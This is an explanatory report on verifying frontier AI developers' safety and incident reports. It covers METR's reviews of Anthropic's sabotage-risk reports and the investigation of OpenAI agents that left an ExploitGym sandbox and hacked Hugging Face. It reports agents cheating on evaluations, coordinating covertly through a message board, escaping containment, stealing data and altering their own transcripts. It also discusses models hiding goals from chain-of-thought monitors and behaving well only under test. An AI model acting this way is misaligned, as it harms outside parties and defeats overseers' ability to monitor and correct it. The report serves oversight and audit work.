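# Checking the safety and incident reports of frontier AI developers

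## What developers report and what it means to check a report

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best-known examples. These companies report, partly to the public and partly to governments, on how dangerous their models could be, which safeguards they use and what has gone wrong. Customers, investors and regulators have to act on those reports, but the companies hold most of the evidence behind them. Checking a report means finding out whether it is accurate and complete, and this practice is still new in AI. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) judged in *Frontier AI Auditing* that AI systems receive less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or the food supply.

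Some researchers first worked on getting companies to disclose information at all. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) proposed that developers disclose information to close the gap between what industry and government know about the newest models. Only governments would receive details of training runs, including upcoming ones. Governments and independent experts would both receive test results and information about incidents, near misses and safeguards, as would other developers that shared information of their own.

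### The documents

Developers now produce some of this, under several names and for several readers. The developer is the author of every document in the table.

| Document | Subject | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The company's own rules for finding and limiting severe risks | The public |
| System card, model card or transparency report | One model at its release: abilities, test results, safeguards | The public |
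| Risk report | The overall risk from the company's models, and the case for accepting it | The public, after redaction |
| Summary of internal-use risk | Risks from models that staff use inside the company | California's Office of Emergency Services, in confidence |
| Incident report | A particular event in which a model caused harm or left its permitted scope | Regulators where the law requires it, otherwise whomever the developer decides to tell |

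A safety framework is largely a set of promises, so checking one mostly means asking whether the company kept them. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research institute GovAI, Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023 and 11 other companies have adopted similar ones. Lawmakers then built on these frameworks. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), for instance, requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it.

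Risk reports are newer and more ambitious than system cards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to risk reports that describe what its models can do, the specific ways they might cause harm and the safeguards in force, and that combine these into one judgement of the overall risk. The company must also explain whether it thinks the benefits justify that risk. It aims to have independent parties review the reports.

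Developers write many incident reports voluntarily. In September 2026, OpenAI published its own scheme for reporting misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what a model's developers intended, and disclosed six more incidents (Wheatley, *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*, 2026).

### Four ways a report can fail

Suppose a developer tests a new model as an agent, a program that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, and reports "no incidents in 10,000 test runs". Most readers would take this to mean that the model did only what it was permitted to do in every run.

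The developer may have made an honest error. Suppose an automatic monitor was meant to read the record of each run and flag any attempt by the model to leave its test environment, but a bug made it skip every run that ended in a crash. The model had tried to leave in 14 of those runs, yet everyone at the company believes the reported zero. The raw records would expose the error if someone read them without relying on the monitor, but a small sample might miss it. If an auditor picks n of the 10,000 records at random, the chance of missing all 14 is roughly (1 − n/10,000)^14, so 500 records give about an even chance of finding at least one, and 1,500 give about a 90 percent chance. An auditor who asks how the monitor treats crashed runs would find the error sooner.

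Now suppose that the monitor worked, staff saw the 14 flags, and somebody wrote zero anyway. The published sentence would be the same, but it would be a lie. The difference is what people knew, so the evidence would be in staff messages, drafts of the report, the tickets engineers opened when the flags came up, and interviews with those engineers. Someone prepared to lie may also have deleted records, so it helps to have logs that whoever wrote the report cannot alter. Ruling out deception therefore takes much deeper access than ruling out error. Brundage and colleagues define four assurance levels, based on how much confidence an audit can support, and expect only the highest to rule out deception.

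In the next version of the example, all 10,000 reported runs were clean, but the report leaves out another 2,000 runs by a different team, in which the model got out twice. An auditor could read all 10,000 records without discovering this omission. Comparing the declared runs with records that weren't compiled for the audit, such as the company's records of computing use, would expose it. Brundage and colleagues use the term "completeness problem" for the general difficulty of confirming that a company has left out nothing that matters.

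A developer can omit incidents from its reports unintentionally, because it cannot report what it has not found. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a security evaluation and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) describes how developers then quickly identified similar incidents at other firms that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. A checker therefore has to ask how hard a developer looked for incidents.

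Finally, the sentence may be true and still mislead. Perhaps the test environment had no network connection, so the model had nowhere to go. Perhaps the developer counted only events that harmed somebody. The word "incident" has no settled meaning, and the available definitions are far apart:

- Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, count events that caused harm and also near misses, which could have caused harm and did not.
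- Three US federal agencies published voluntary guidance in October 2026 with a narrower idea, the control incident. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, explains that an agent's significant uninstructed action against its operator's controls qualifies even if it affects nobody outside the company.
- California's threshold for mandatory reports is much higher. State officials said that the Hugging Face attack did not meet it, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*.

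A developer could thus go from reporting dozens of incidents to reporting none from the same runs by changing its definition of an incident. To detect this, a checker needs the test protocol, including the definition of an incident, the time limits and the access given to the model. Ideally, the checker would also have a new set of runs made under conditions close to real use.

Even under fair test conditions, zero incidents in 10,000 independent runs is compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a true rate of up to about 3 in 10,000 (the rate p at which (1 − p)^10,000 falls to 0.05). At that upper limit, if customers gave the model a million similar tasks a day, there would be about 300 incidents daily. A developer could truthfully report the zero without giving this range.

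### Discrepancies and materiality

The first sign of one of these failures is usually a discrepancy between the report and another record, or between two parts of the report. Suppose the invented developer reports 10,000 runs but its computing records show 10,400. The extra 400 may be restarts after crashes or a batch that somebody chose to leave out. The checker cannot tell from the discrepancy alone whether it came from an honest error or a lie.

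Checkers cannot investigate every mismatch, so they use a test of materiality. A misstatement or omission is material if it would change what a reader of the report would conclude or do. The size of a numerical error is a poor guide to whether it is material. Correcting 10,000 runs to 9,990 would matter to almost no one, but correcting zero incidents to one could change a decision about releasing the model. The California Legislature forbade developers to make a "materially false or misleading" statement about catastrophic risk but did not define "materially".

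The problems developers report can be very small. Anthropic's public log of changes to its safety framework (Anthropic, 2026) includes a review from October 2024 in which the company listed four areas where it had fallen short of its own rules. In one, it had finished a round of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline. In another, some tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, which are ways of getting a model to show its full ability, such as letting it reason step by step or keeping the best of several attempts.

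Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk. That is easy to accept for the three days. The missing techniques are a harder case, because without them a test for dangerous abilities can make a model look less capable than it is. Anthropic had recorded the gap in an internal report and thought it unlikely that the tests had missed much. It may well have been right, but it was deciding whether its own shortfall was material.

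### Verification, evaluation and audit

Brundage and colleagues distinguish between verification, evaluation and audit, three words that people use loosely. Verification means checking whether a specific claim is true, and it is most valuable when whoever made the claim did not select the evidence. Evaluation is any activity that measures or analyses the properties of a model or of the organisation that runs it. An audit is a systematic examination, by a qualified party, of an organisation's records, technology and claims, to assure others that its information is accurate or that it meets a standard. For frontier AI, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to be independent, to have deep access to non-public information, and to do both verification and evaluation.

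To verify the invented report, someone would check the records to establish whether there were 10,000 runs and no incidents. An evaluator would instead run new tests on the model and count the incidents. Verification could confirm the developer's statement about its own tests even if the model escapes in the evaluator's tests or is dangerous in situations that nobody tried. An auditor would do some verification and some evaluation, compare the developer's testing with a stated standard, and tell the reader how far to trust the result.

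If auditors only verify a company's claims, a company that claims little gives them little to check. Brundage and colleagues give the example of a developer whose only claim is that it thought about safety before releasing its system. An auditor could confirm this without anyone learning anything useful. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to hold companies to outside standards, including informal good practice, as well as to their own claims.

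### Why public material is not enough

A reader with a system card and access to the public product can check very little of what a developer reports. Much of the evidence is confidential, often for good reason. Training records contain trade secrets, and a detailed account of how a model might help someone build a biological weapon would help people who want to build one. Tests of the public product also cannot cover models that a company uses only internally or offers only to certain customers.

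Developers also tend not to disclose the conditions of their tests. Brundage and colleagues judge that public information is rarely detailed enough to establish exactly how a company ran an evaluation, whether the result carries over to other settings, or whether the company softened or withheld bad findings. Without those details, a reader of the invented report cannot tell whether its zero means anything. Brundage and colleagues also surveyed practice up to December 2025 and found that most outside evaluators had only the access of an ordinary user. Some system cards mentioned outside evaluators without naming them, so a sceptical reader could not contact them.

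Developers who give outsiders access to test their models usually do so under private contracts, and they can influence when the outsiders test, what they test and what they publish. A reader who finds a favourable outside review in a system card cannot tell whether the company commissioned other reviews and withheld them.

Outsiders can still discover some incidents. According to GovAI, the public learned of the recent incidents from independent research, government evaluators, companies that AI agents had broken into, and the developers' own announcements. A company that agents have attacked can report the attack because it has its own evidence, but if an agent switches off a monitor inside its developer's network, only the developer has the traces.

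The developer also has reasons to keep quiet about them. The company that decides whether a model is safe enough to release also gains from releasing it early. Hoefer adds that a plaintiff or prosecutor could use a candid incident report as readily as a safety engineer could, because it sets out what failed and what engineers knew at the time. Wei and Heim examined incident reporting in nine safety-critical industries and found that few systems serve both learning and accountability, since the prospect of a fine can deter people from filing reports that others would learn from. These incentives make the developer's word weak evidence on its own, though they don't show that any particular report is false.

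### Three questions that AI cases cannot yet settle

Outsiders began checking AI developers' reports so recently that there is little evidence from AI on how much checking achieves. It is unclear what following up a small discrepancy can reveal, and nuclear inspectors faced the same problem in North Korea in 1992. Nobody has shown that AI developers report more honestly when they expect a check, though researchers have run field experiments on that effect in pollution control and taxation. Staff are usually the first to know what a model has done, but they work for the company being checked, so it matters how their employment affects what they report. The longest record on that comes from aviation, where Boeing's own employees did part of the work of certifying its aircraft.

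## Outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests what AI models can do and how dangerous they might be. Between October 2025 and May 2026, it published reviews of three of Anthropic's risk assessments after seeing material that the company kept from the public. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its work, but AI companies give it access to their models and credits to use them. METR needs that access for its research, so it has some reason to stay on good terms with the companies it reviews.

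### A checklist and one interview

The first review covered a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by the models Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. Anthropic (2025) described the report as practice for reports that its safety framework might later require. It defined sabotage risk as the risk that a model, acting on its own and against its developer's intentions, contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. The model might plant a weakness in code, corrupt the training data of later models or copy itself out of the company's control. Anthropic judged this risk very low but not negligible. It argued that Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and probably had no stable dangerous goals.

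For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied the unredacted report, a draft review by an internal team, sample data from its tests of Opus 4's behaviour, and its evidence that the model had not crossed a threshold for autonomy. METR then sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions on which its judgement would depend, and asked the company to say whether each was true. One was that nobody had trained the model in a way that would quietly reduce a dangerous ability. Others concerned the chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers.

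Developers monitor a model's chain of thought for signs of bad intentions. If training penalises the model for writing such intentions down, it may learn to omit them while still acting on them. Anthropic first answered that it had put negligible pressure of this kind on the model. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

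METR also asked how Anthropic had checked its monitors, what staff knew about a deceptive persona in early versions of the model, and how much computing power had grown between models. Anthropic shared evidence on all three, but METR could not directly verify the estimates of computing power. METR asked whether any employee had blown the whistle on the report or the documents behind it. Anthropic replied that it had received no reports that it had broken its own safety policy on matters related to sabotage.

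To test the checklist answers, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen them. Anthropic posted an open call for volunteers and let METR contact them and other staff privately. By publication, METR had managed one interview and found no substantial inconsistency.

METR's earlier measurements of how long a software task Opus 4 could complete supported the claim that the model was unreliable at complex tasks. METR had much less evidence for the claim about hidden reasoning, where it disagreed most with Anthropic. It thought Opus 4 might have learned to pursue a bad aim, or to recognise a test, without putting this into words. If so, good behaviour in Anthropic's tests would be weaker evidence than the company supposed. METR also thought Anthropic had not explained how hard it would be for a model to sabotage safety research or poison training data. It still agreed that the risk was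 low, partly because Opus 4 was not very capable.

METR advised Anthropic that if it wanted to rely on not having found incidents, it should put more effort into collecting and documenting them, and share them with reviewers. This advice is relevant to every report of "no incidents".

### Whether Claude Opus 4.6 could hide its goals

Anthropic made a similar case for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, again concluding that the risk was very low but not negligible. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic supplied a draft of its internal review and the five passages it had redacted from the public version of its report. It also answered more than two dozen questions.

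METR agreed with the conclusion, but much of the argument relied on the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from Anthropic's tests, which METR marked "uncertain". Many of the tests were artificial scenarios, and a model that recognises a scenario as a test may behave well only for that reason. Anthropic had not investigated in depth how often this happened or how it changed the results.

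METR's own tests of the length of tasks that the models could complete had also found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. METR warned that it had not used identical procedures to detect cheating in the two models. Cheating on a software task is far less serious than plotting a catastrophe, but METR reasoned that if Anthropic's tests had missed this behaviour, they could have missed others.

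Some of the most useful information came from private correspondence. Anthropic had reported experiments testing whether a model can complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention. It told METR that these experiments had methodological problems and that Opus 4.6 was probably worse at the task than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about this ability, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

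Anthropic had also run an automatic scan of training tasks to find any that might reward a model for seeking power, but the scan failed to run on 4 percent of the tasks. The hypothetical monitor that skipped every crashed run had a similar gap. Anthropic had people do a basic review of the unscanned tasks, which seemed no more worrying than the rest. This largely reassured METR.

Anthropic monitored about 10 percent of internal Opus 4.6 activity in Claude Code, its tool for programming with the model, and METR recommended getting closer to 100 percent. Monitoring only a tenth of the activity can easily miss rare misbehaviour.

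METR added that it was more confident in its conclusion because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents. That kind of evidence doesn't exist yet when a company decides whether to release a model.

### A survey of 16 employees

Anthropic's autonomy tests had become too easy to show whether a model was approaching a dangerous level, so the company surveyed 16 of its staff instead. It asked them whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to its tools. Anthropic reported that none believed it could.

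That answer was the main evidence in the section on automated research and development in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic argued that a model unable to replace the company's junior researchers could not automate AI research, and that AI research was a good early indicator for other sciences. It concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research in any field was very low. METR published its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) in May. Anthropic supplied the survey questions, details of its follow-up with participants, an internal review and some results from its monitoring of the pace of research for METR's review.

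METR found that the survey could not support such a strong conclusion. The lowest available answer to the main question was "unlikely", defined on the form as a chance below 50 percent. If all 16 employees had thought the chance was 40 percent, Anthropic would have got the same result. Staff could also see from the survey's title and opening that the company would use it to decide whether the model had reached a danger threshold, and one heading referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR had also learned from its own trials with programmers to distrust people's estimates of how much AI affects their work.

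The count was also wrong. Three of the 16 had at first answered that such a replacement was likely, and two that it was already possible. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that they had misread the question or changed their minds. In March, METR objected that the follow-up might have put pressure on them, but accepted that all five ended with a negative answer. By May, Anthropic had told METR that one of the five never answered the question directly, so only 15 people had put the chance below 50 percent. Anthropic had counted the missing answer as the sixteenth, and METR repeated the wrong count in March because it took the company's summary on trust.

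METR also disputed the reasoning from the survey to the conclusion. Anthropic had given no argument for its assumption that AI research would become automatable before dangerous work in biology or cybersecurity. AI might also speed up research dramatically while still far from replacing people, for instance if models ran and analysed every experiment and humans only chose the direction.

METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but in the summary of its original review it called the evidence inadequate and wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion on that evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of its own test results and because, after months of public use, nobody had credibly reported that Opus 4.6 was automating a science.

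### Two reviews of the same report

If a reviewer comments on a draft and then reviews only the corrected version, readers can't tell how good the company's own work was. For this reason, METR (2026) published two reviews of Anthropic's risk report for Opus 4.6, one of the version it received on 11 February and one of the revision Anthropic sent on 3 March. It advised readers to rely on the first review. METR did the same in May for the section on automated research.

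The second *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) drops two significant and six minor objections, along with one that Anthropic had already answered privately. The last concerned a test of whether a model could misbehave so rarely that nobody would notice before release. Anthropic had reported only that it had failed to get the model's best performance on the test. It had told METR privately that the score was low, and it added this to the revised report. METR also moved from mostly to fully agreeing that Anthropic's training methods were relatively unlikely to produce a model with dangerous goals. But METR remained uncertain whether Opus 4.6 could hide bad goals, and it kept its two main objections, to the tests of the model's behaviour and to the weak evidence on the limits of its abilities.

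Comparing the two therefore separates the problems Anthropic could fix by rewriting from those that would take new experiments. The May reviews show the same distinction. METR removed its objection to the miscounted survey answer from its updated review because it expected Anthropic to correct the error, but it still judged the evidence inadequate.

In October 2025, METR published a single review, of the final text of Anthropic's report. According to a footnote, an earlier version of the review contained 17 minor and six significant objections, while the published version contained nine minor and three significant ones. Readers could tell that the report had improved, but they saw only a few examples of what had been wrong with it.

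METR wrote its second reviews before Anthropic published the revised reports, so they cover the text METR expected Anthropic to publish, which might differ from the published version. METR promised another review if the differences affected its opinion.

### Judging what Anthropic removed

Redaction, the removal of information before publication, can protect a trade secret or hide a weakness, and readers cannot tell which from a blacked-out line. For the pilot report, Anthropic asked METR to judge its redactions by four criteria, and METR used the same four for Opus 4.6:

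- Scope: what kind of information the company removed, and how much.
- Justification: whether the reviewer agrees with the reasons that the company gives in public.
- Balance: whether the redactions weigh the company's legitimate interests fairly against society's interest in transparency.
- Materiality: whether anything removed bears on the reviewer's substantive disagreements with the report.

In October 2025, METR found the redactions in Anthropic's risk report small, clearly marked and reasonable. Only the redacted passages comparing the models' abilities mattered to its assessment. METR recommended that Anthropic summarise those passages for the public, and Anthropic added some detail.

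METR was similarly satisfied with the five redactions in the Opus 4.6 report, but not with all of their labels. Anthropic had marked one passage as intellectual property when it contained none, though METR agreed that the passage was commercially sensitive. METR also thought Anthropic could have published part of another passage with little downside.

These criteria cover only what a company writes in a report and then removes, so a company could meet all four by leaving awkward material out of the first draft. Anthropic privately gave METR information that appeared in no version of the Opus 4.6 report, and METR did not review whether the report should have included it. The section on automated research relied heavily on unpublished evidence but had no redactions for METR to judge.

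### What METR took on trust

Many of the claims in these reports rested on Anthropic's good faith. METR could run its own tests on the models, but it depended largely on documents and answers from Anthropic to learn what had happened inside the company. It had only the company's word about whistleblowing, and it could check the October checklist against only one employee's account. In May it saw only summaries of the conversations with the five survey participants.

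Anthropic was also the source of several corrections. Its staff discovered the training pressure on the chain of thought, and they told METR about the faulty experiments, the failed scans and the missing survey answer. The company was commendably candid in those cases, but a developer that wanted to game the process could have kept quiet about all four problems, and METR would probably not have found out. Reviews of this kind can catch honest errors, especially when the reviewer asks how the company knows something, but they cannot rule out deception. Brundage and colleagues would require their highest level of assurance for that.

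Anthropic also had some control over publication. In 2026 it could veto METR's reviews. METR attributed this to the process being at a pilot stage and wanted the arrangement to end. Anthropic let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so readers could have noticed if one never appeared. Anthropic made little use of its control. METR reworded one minor point about training in the March reviews, and Anthropic redacted nothing from the May reviews.

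No outside body forced Anthropic to accept these reviews. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic set up to hold it to its mission, can request an outside review of the company's August 2026 risk report. thezvi (2026) noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not done so. METR (2026) reviewed two sections of the report anyway, in October and November.

### How fast Anthropic's models are improving

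The section on automated research in that August report covered how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work, a question METR had raised in May. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic reported that AI assistance had made its research significantly faster, but it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI. In its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the company estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to the blogger thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

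On 5 November METR published the results of a much deeper investigation. From 12 August to 29 October, its staff had worked with Anthropic, interviewing employees and using data on training, computing power and unreleased models. Their main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into one number. According to the Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), the scores of Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

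According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's overall conclusion was that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks at roughly twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The index behind this estimate measures work that is easy to mark as right or wrong, so it may exaggerate the real improvement, and the earlier period may have been unusually slow. METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, also with great uncertainty. It gave little weight to informal polls in which staff estimated that AI made them up to 12 times as productive.

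Anthropic's August statement and METR's figure are based on different comparisons, though they sound contradictory. Anthropic compared its research with the same research done without AI, while METR compared the current growth of test scores with past growth, whatever the cause.

METR's estimates could put AI's effect on either side of Anthropic's threshold, depending on how much of the yearly gain comes from growing computing power, which AI assistance does not directly speed up. In the example where the yearly gain rises from 10 points to 19, AI would account for 80 percent of the extra nine, or about seven points. Without AI the score would rise by about 12 points a year, so AI would be multiplying the pace by about 1.6. But if computing power supplied five points a year both before and after, the contribution from research rose from five points to 14, and would have been only about seven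 without AI. On that assumption, AI has doubled the pace of research. METR's figure therefore does not refute Anthropic's statement, and settling the matter would require a breakdown of where the gains came from.

The dates differ too. METR based its estimate partly on models that finished training between July and October. Anthropic had reported a figure of 1.7 in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5. According to Infobae, METR said its own figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models.

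However, the definitions and dates do not fully excuse the August report. KSL reports that METR compared the public version with a private one and with other internal data, and concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". That is a criticism of the impression Anthropic gave at the time, even if the company's sentence about doubling was literally true.

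The difference could matter. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the company already appeared to have crossed it, based on her reading of the policy and her colleagues' findings. Thezvi quotes her statement.

### What a reader can check

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages to Anthropic, which redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic had also refused a few of METR's requests for data. METR acknowledged that the public must rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal, according to The Indian Express. Months earlier, METR had been able to state in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a study of four developers including Anthropic, that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions apart from exceptions noted in the text.

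Outsiders can test only Anthropic's released models without its permission, which limits what they can learn about its progress. As thezvi points out, someone who looked only at public models could argue that Anthropic's progress had jumped once, with its Mythos model, and otherwise continued at the old rate. The unreleased models make that argument hard to sustain. Anthropic also redacted METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, such as limits on computing power or data. Readers know that METR saw no significant bottleneck for the next 12 months and was not confident about this, but they cannot examine its reasoning.

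Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining exactly what was driving the speed-up would reveal commercially sensitive information and could give other developers a "roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks that concerned METR.

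The argument is plausible, since a description of an effective research method would help a competitor whatever the reason for publishing it. It also suits Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public and had its own reasons to protect its methods. The same passages could be both dangerous and valuable, so outside readers cannot judge how much of the redaction was needed for safety. McCandlish promised that in the following weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace, including where it stood against its Responsible Scaling Policy.

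## The on-site investigation of the Hugging Face attack

In its reviews of Anthropic, METR tested the company's arguments about harm its models might do. In the summer of 2026, two METR researchers helped investigate an attack that OpenAI's models had already carried out, and they read the raw records at OpenAI's offices.

The attack began with ExploitGym, a test that OpenAI used to measure how well its models could hack. In each task, an agent had to break into a piece of software through a particular weakness and bring back a hidden code, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI had confined each agent to a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, but agents stuck on impossible tasks began leaving messages for one another in Artifactory, a program that supplied them with software packages. They also found a way through Artifactory to the internet. On 10 July, one of them discovered exposed login credentials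 for Hugging Face accounts, and from 11 to 13 July agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, ran their own commands on dozens of servers and copied private data. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI connected the intrusion to its agents on 20 July, while investigating a security alert on its own network, and disclosed this the next day.

### The terms of the investigation

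OpenAI soon came under pressure to explain more. On 23 July its president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions, saying that the company was still investigating. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) described the demands the next day. OpenAI promised a technical report, and on 29 July OpenAI (2026) announced that METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, would assess how the models had behaved.

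Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, carried out the investigation. They spent six days at OpenAI and published their report on 26 August, the same day OpenAI published its own. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) sets out the terms of the investigation in detail. OpenAI gave the team about $400,000 worth of free use of its models for the analysis.

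The investigators relied mainly on a copy of the agents' main message board and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and chain of thought. The message board had 1.2 million entries, mostly fragments of files, which made up more than 70,000 messages and files. The investigators also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. They could not search OpenAI's systems, so they had to request data and wait for OpenAI to supply it. About 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. The investigators could not run the unreleased model, and OpenAI said it had blocked its own researchers from using it too.

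OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they collaborated, and, at OpenAI's request, whether ExploitGym itself had contributed.

OpenAI also set the dates, 26 June to 13 July, though nearly all the transcripts came from 7 July or later. It chose the end date because the last serious attack on Hugging Face happened that day. The investigators could check this, since Hugging Face reported cutting off access on 13 July and the transcripts were consistent with this. OpenAI said it chose the start date because agents first gained administrator control of Artifactory on 26 June. Checking whether they had done so earlier was outside the investigators' remit.

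The investigators could not examine two sets of events outside those dates. Agents had been leaving one another messages during training since May, and after 13 July they broke further into OpenAI's own network. The investigators also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, its internal investigation or its plans to prevent a repeat. They did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and it was not their job to confirm its claims.

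Even within the dates covered, the seven questions left out the conduct of OpenAI's staff. OpenAI says that on 27 June a security alert led staff to discover that agents were using Artifactory as a message board, and that the people on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. None of the questions covered that decision.

### Three visits

OpenAI originally planned a single two-day visit. The investigators arrived on the evening of 29 July and started with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, plus 150,000 reconstructed entries from the message board. They asked for more, and OpenAI supplied about 200 further transcripts. It also supplied the full copy of the board, but so late on the last day that they had little time to use it. In a draft sent on 1 August, the investigators wrote that they could not draw confident conclusions because they were unsure how OpenAI had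 assembled the data and how much was missing.

On 3 August, Wijk and colleagues proposed a much broader set of data, but offered to go ahead without it if their report could state clearly what might be missing. OpenAI accepted the offer because assembling everything would have taken much longer. It invited the team back on 5 and 6 August to clarify how it had built the existing datasets. The team learned that OpenAI had found the transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems. Such a search is more likely to find agents that visibly took part in the attack, and it can miss those that helped prepare it or stayed out of it.

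During the second visit, the team worked out roughly when each action had happened and began matching messages to the agents that wrote and read them. This helped the team better understand how agents reasoned about ethical limits and divided up their work, but it still couldn't judge how sophisticated the agents' coordination was.

The matching also suggested that the team's transcripts were incomplete. Of 100 messages picked at random, 15 concerned the attack, and the team could trace only three of those 15 to its transcripts. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and traced six. It then repeated the test with about 300 messages about the attack and traced a quarter of them. After allowing for missed matches, this suggested that the transcripts held roughly 30 percent of the relevant activity. The investigators had warned in their second draft that they might be missing important events. On 12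 August OpenAI invited them back to study a more complete set of transcripts.

For the third visit, on 15 and 16 August, OpenAI selected transcripts by a rule that outsiders could understand and assess. It took the ExploitGym transcripts from 7 to 13 July, for both models, that mentioned the main message board. This produced 1,196 transcripts, some of which the team already had. The investigators repeated their test with 100 messages. This time they found the exact action behind 93 of them and traced six more to a likely author, leaving one unexplained. (Their detailed breakdown adds up to 101, presumably because one message appears twice, but the difference is immaterial.)

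Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for "well over 95%" of the activity on the board. "Well over" is slightly generous, because with one miss in 100, the bottom of a 95 percent confidence range is about 95 percent. Parts of many transcripts were missing, so they estimated that they could read a little over 90 percent of the activity. Both figures are a large improvement on 30 percent.

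With the fuller data, the team could follow a message from its author to the agents that acted on it, and so reconstruct how large joint projects had developed and how one of them had led to the attack. The team also learned that "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing in the messages, was usually the name of an agent that had handed out hundreds of assignments, and not a stage in a project as they had thought. They also discovered that agents had altered some of the transcripts, which an earlier search for deception had missed. If the investigation had ended on 31 July as planned, the public would have received a report with no confident conclusions and no warning that some of the evidence was false.

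### How many agents, and what they wanted

About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The second figure is an estimate based on an AI model's classification of the transcripts. OpenAI's August account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), named two models, but one model can run as any number of agents at once. OpenAI also described the agents as a "swarm". It did not claim that there were only one or two agents, although the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) presented the figure of 700 as a correction, with 700 agents taking part "instead of one or two".

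OpenAI left the number of agents out of that post, although it had read the investigators' drafts and could have used their figure. The omission doesn't contradict the investigators' report, and it is minor because the post links to that report. Hugging Face's analysis counted automated actions instead of agents and found about 17,600 over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

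OpenAI called cheating by looking up solutions online "a primary driver" of the incident, whereas Wijk and colleagues thought that agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how ExploitGym's automatic scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the message board, agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and expected the scorer to reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Cotra compared them to students who steal an answer key and then look for the surveillance footage that could expose them.

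Later in the same post, OpenAI also described this behaviour, explaining that reasoning about the scorer had kept many agents working on the attack days after they had found the right flag. The two accounts therefore include both motives but differ over which mattered more.

The evidence favours the investigators' account, but not overwhelmingly. Their best evidence is an AI model's classification of the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model labelled 97 of the agents as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' transcripts. When limited to one main motive per agent, it labelled about 60 percent as mainly interested in the scorer and about 30 percent as mainly interested in solutions or transcripts. The team did not have time to check these labels carefully, and the categories overlap, since an agent might want another agent's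 transcript to learn about the scorer.

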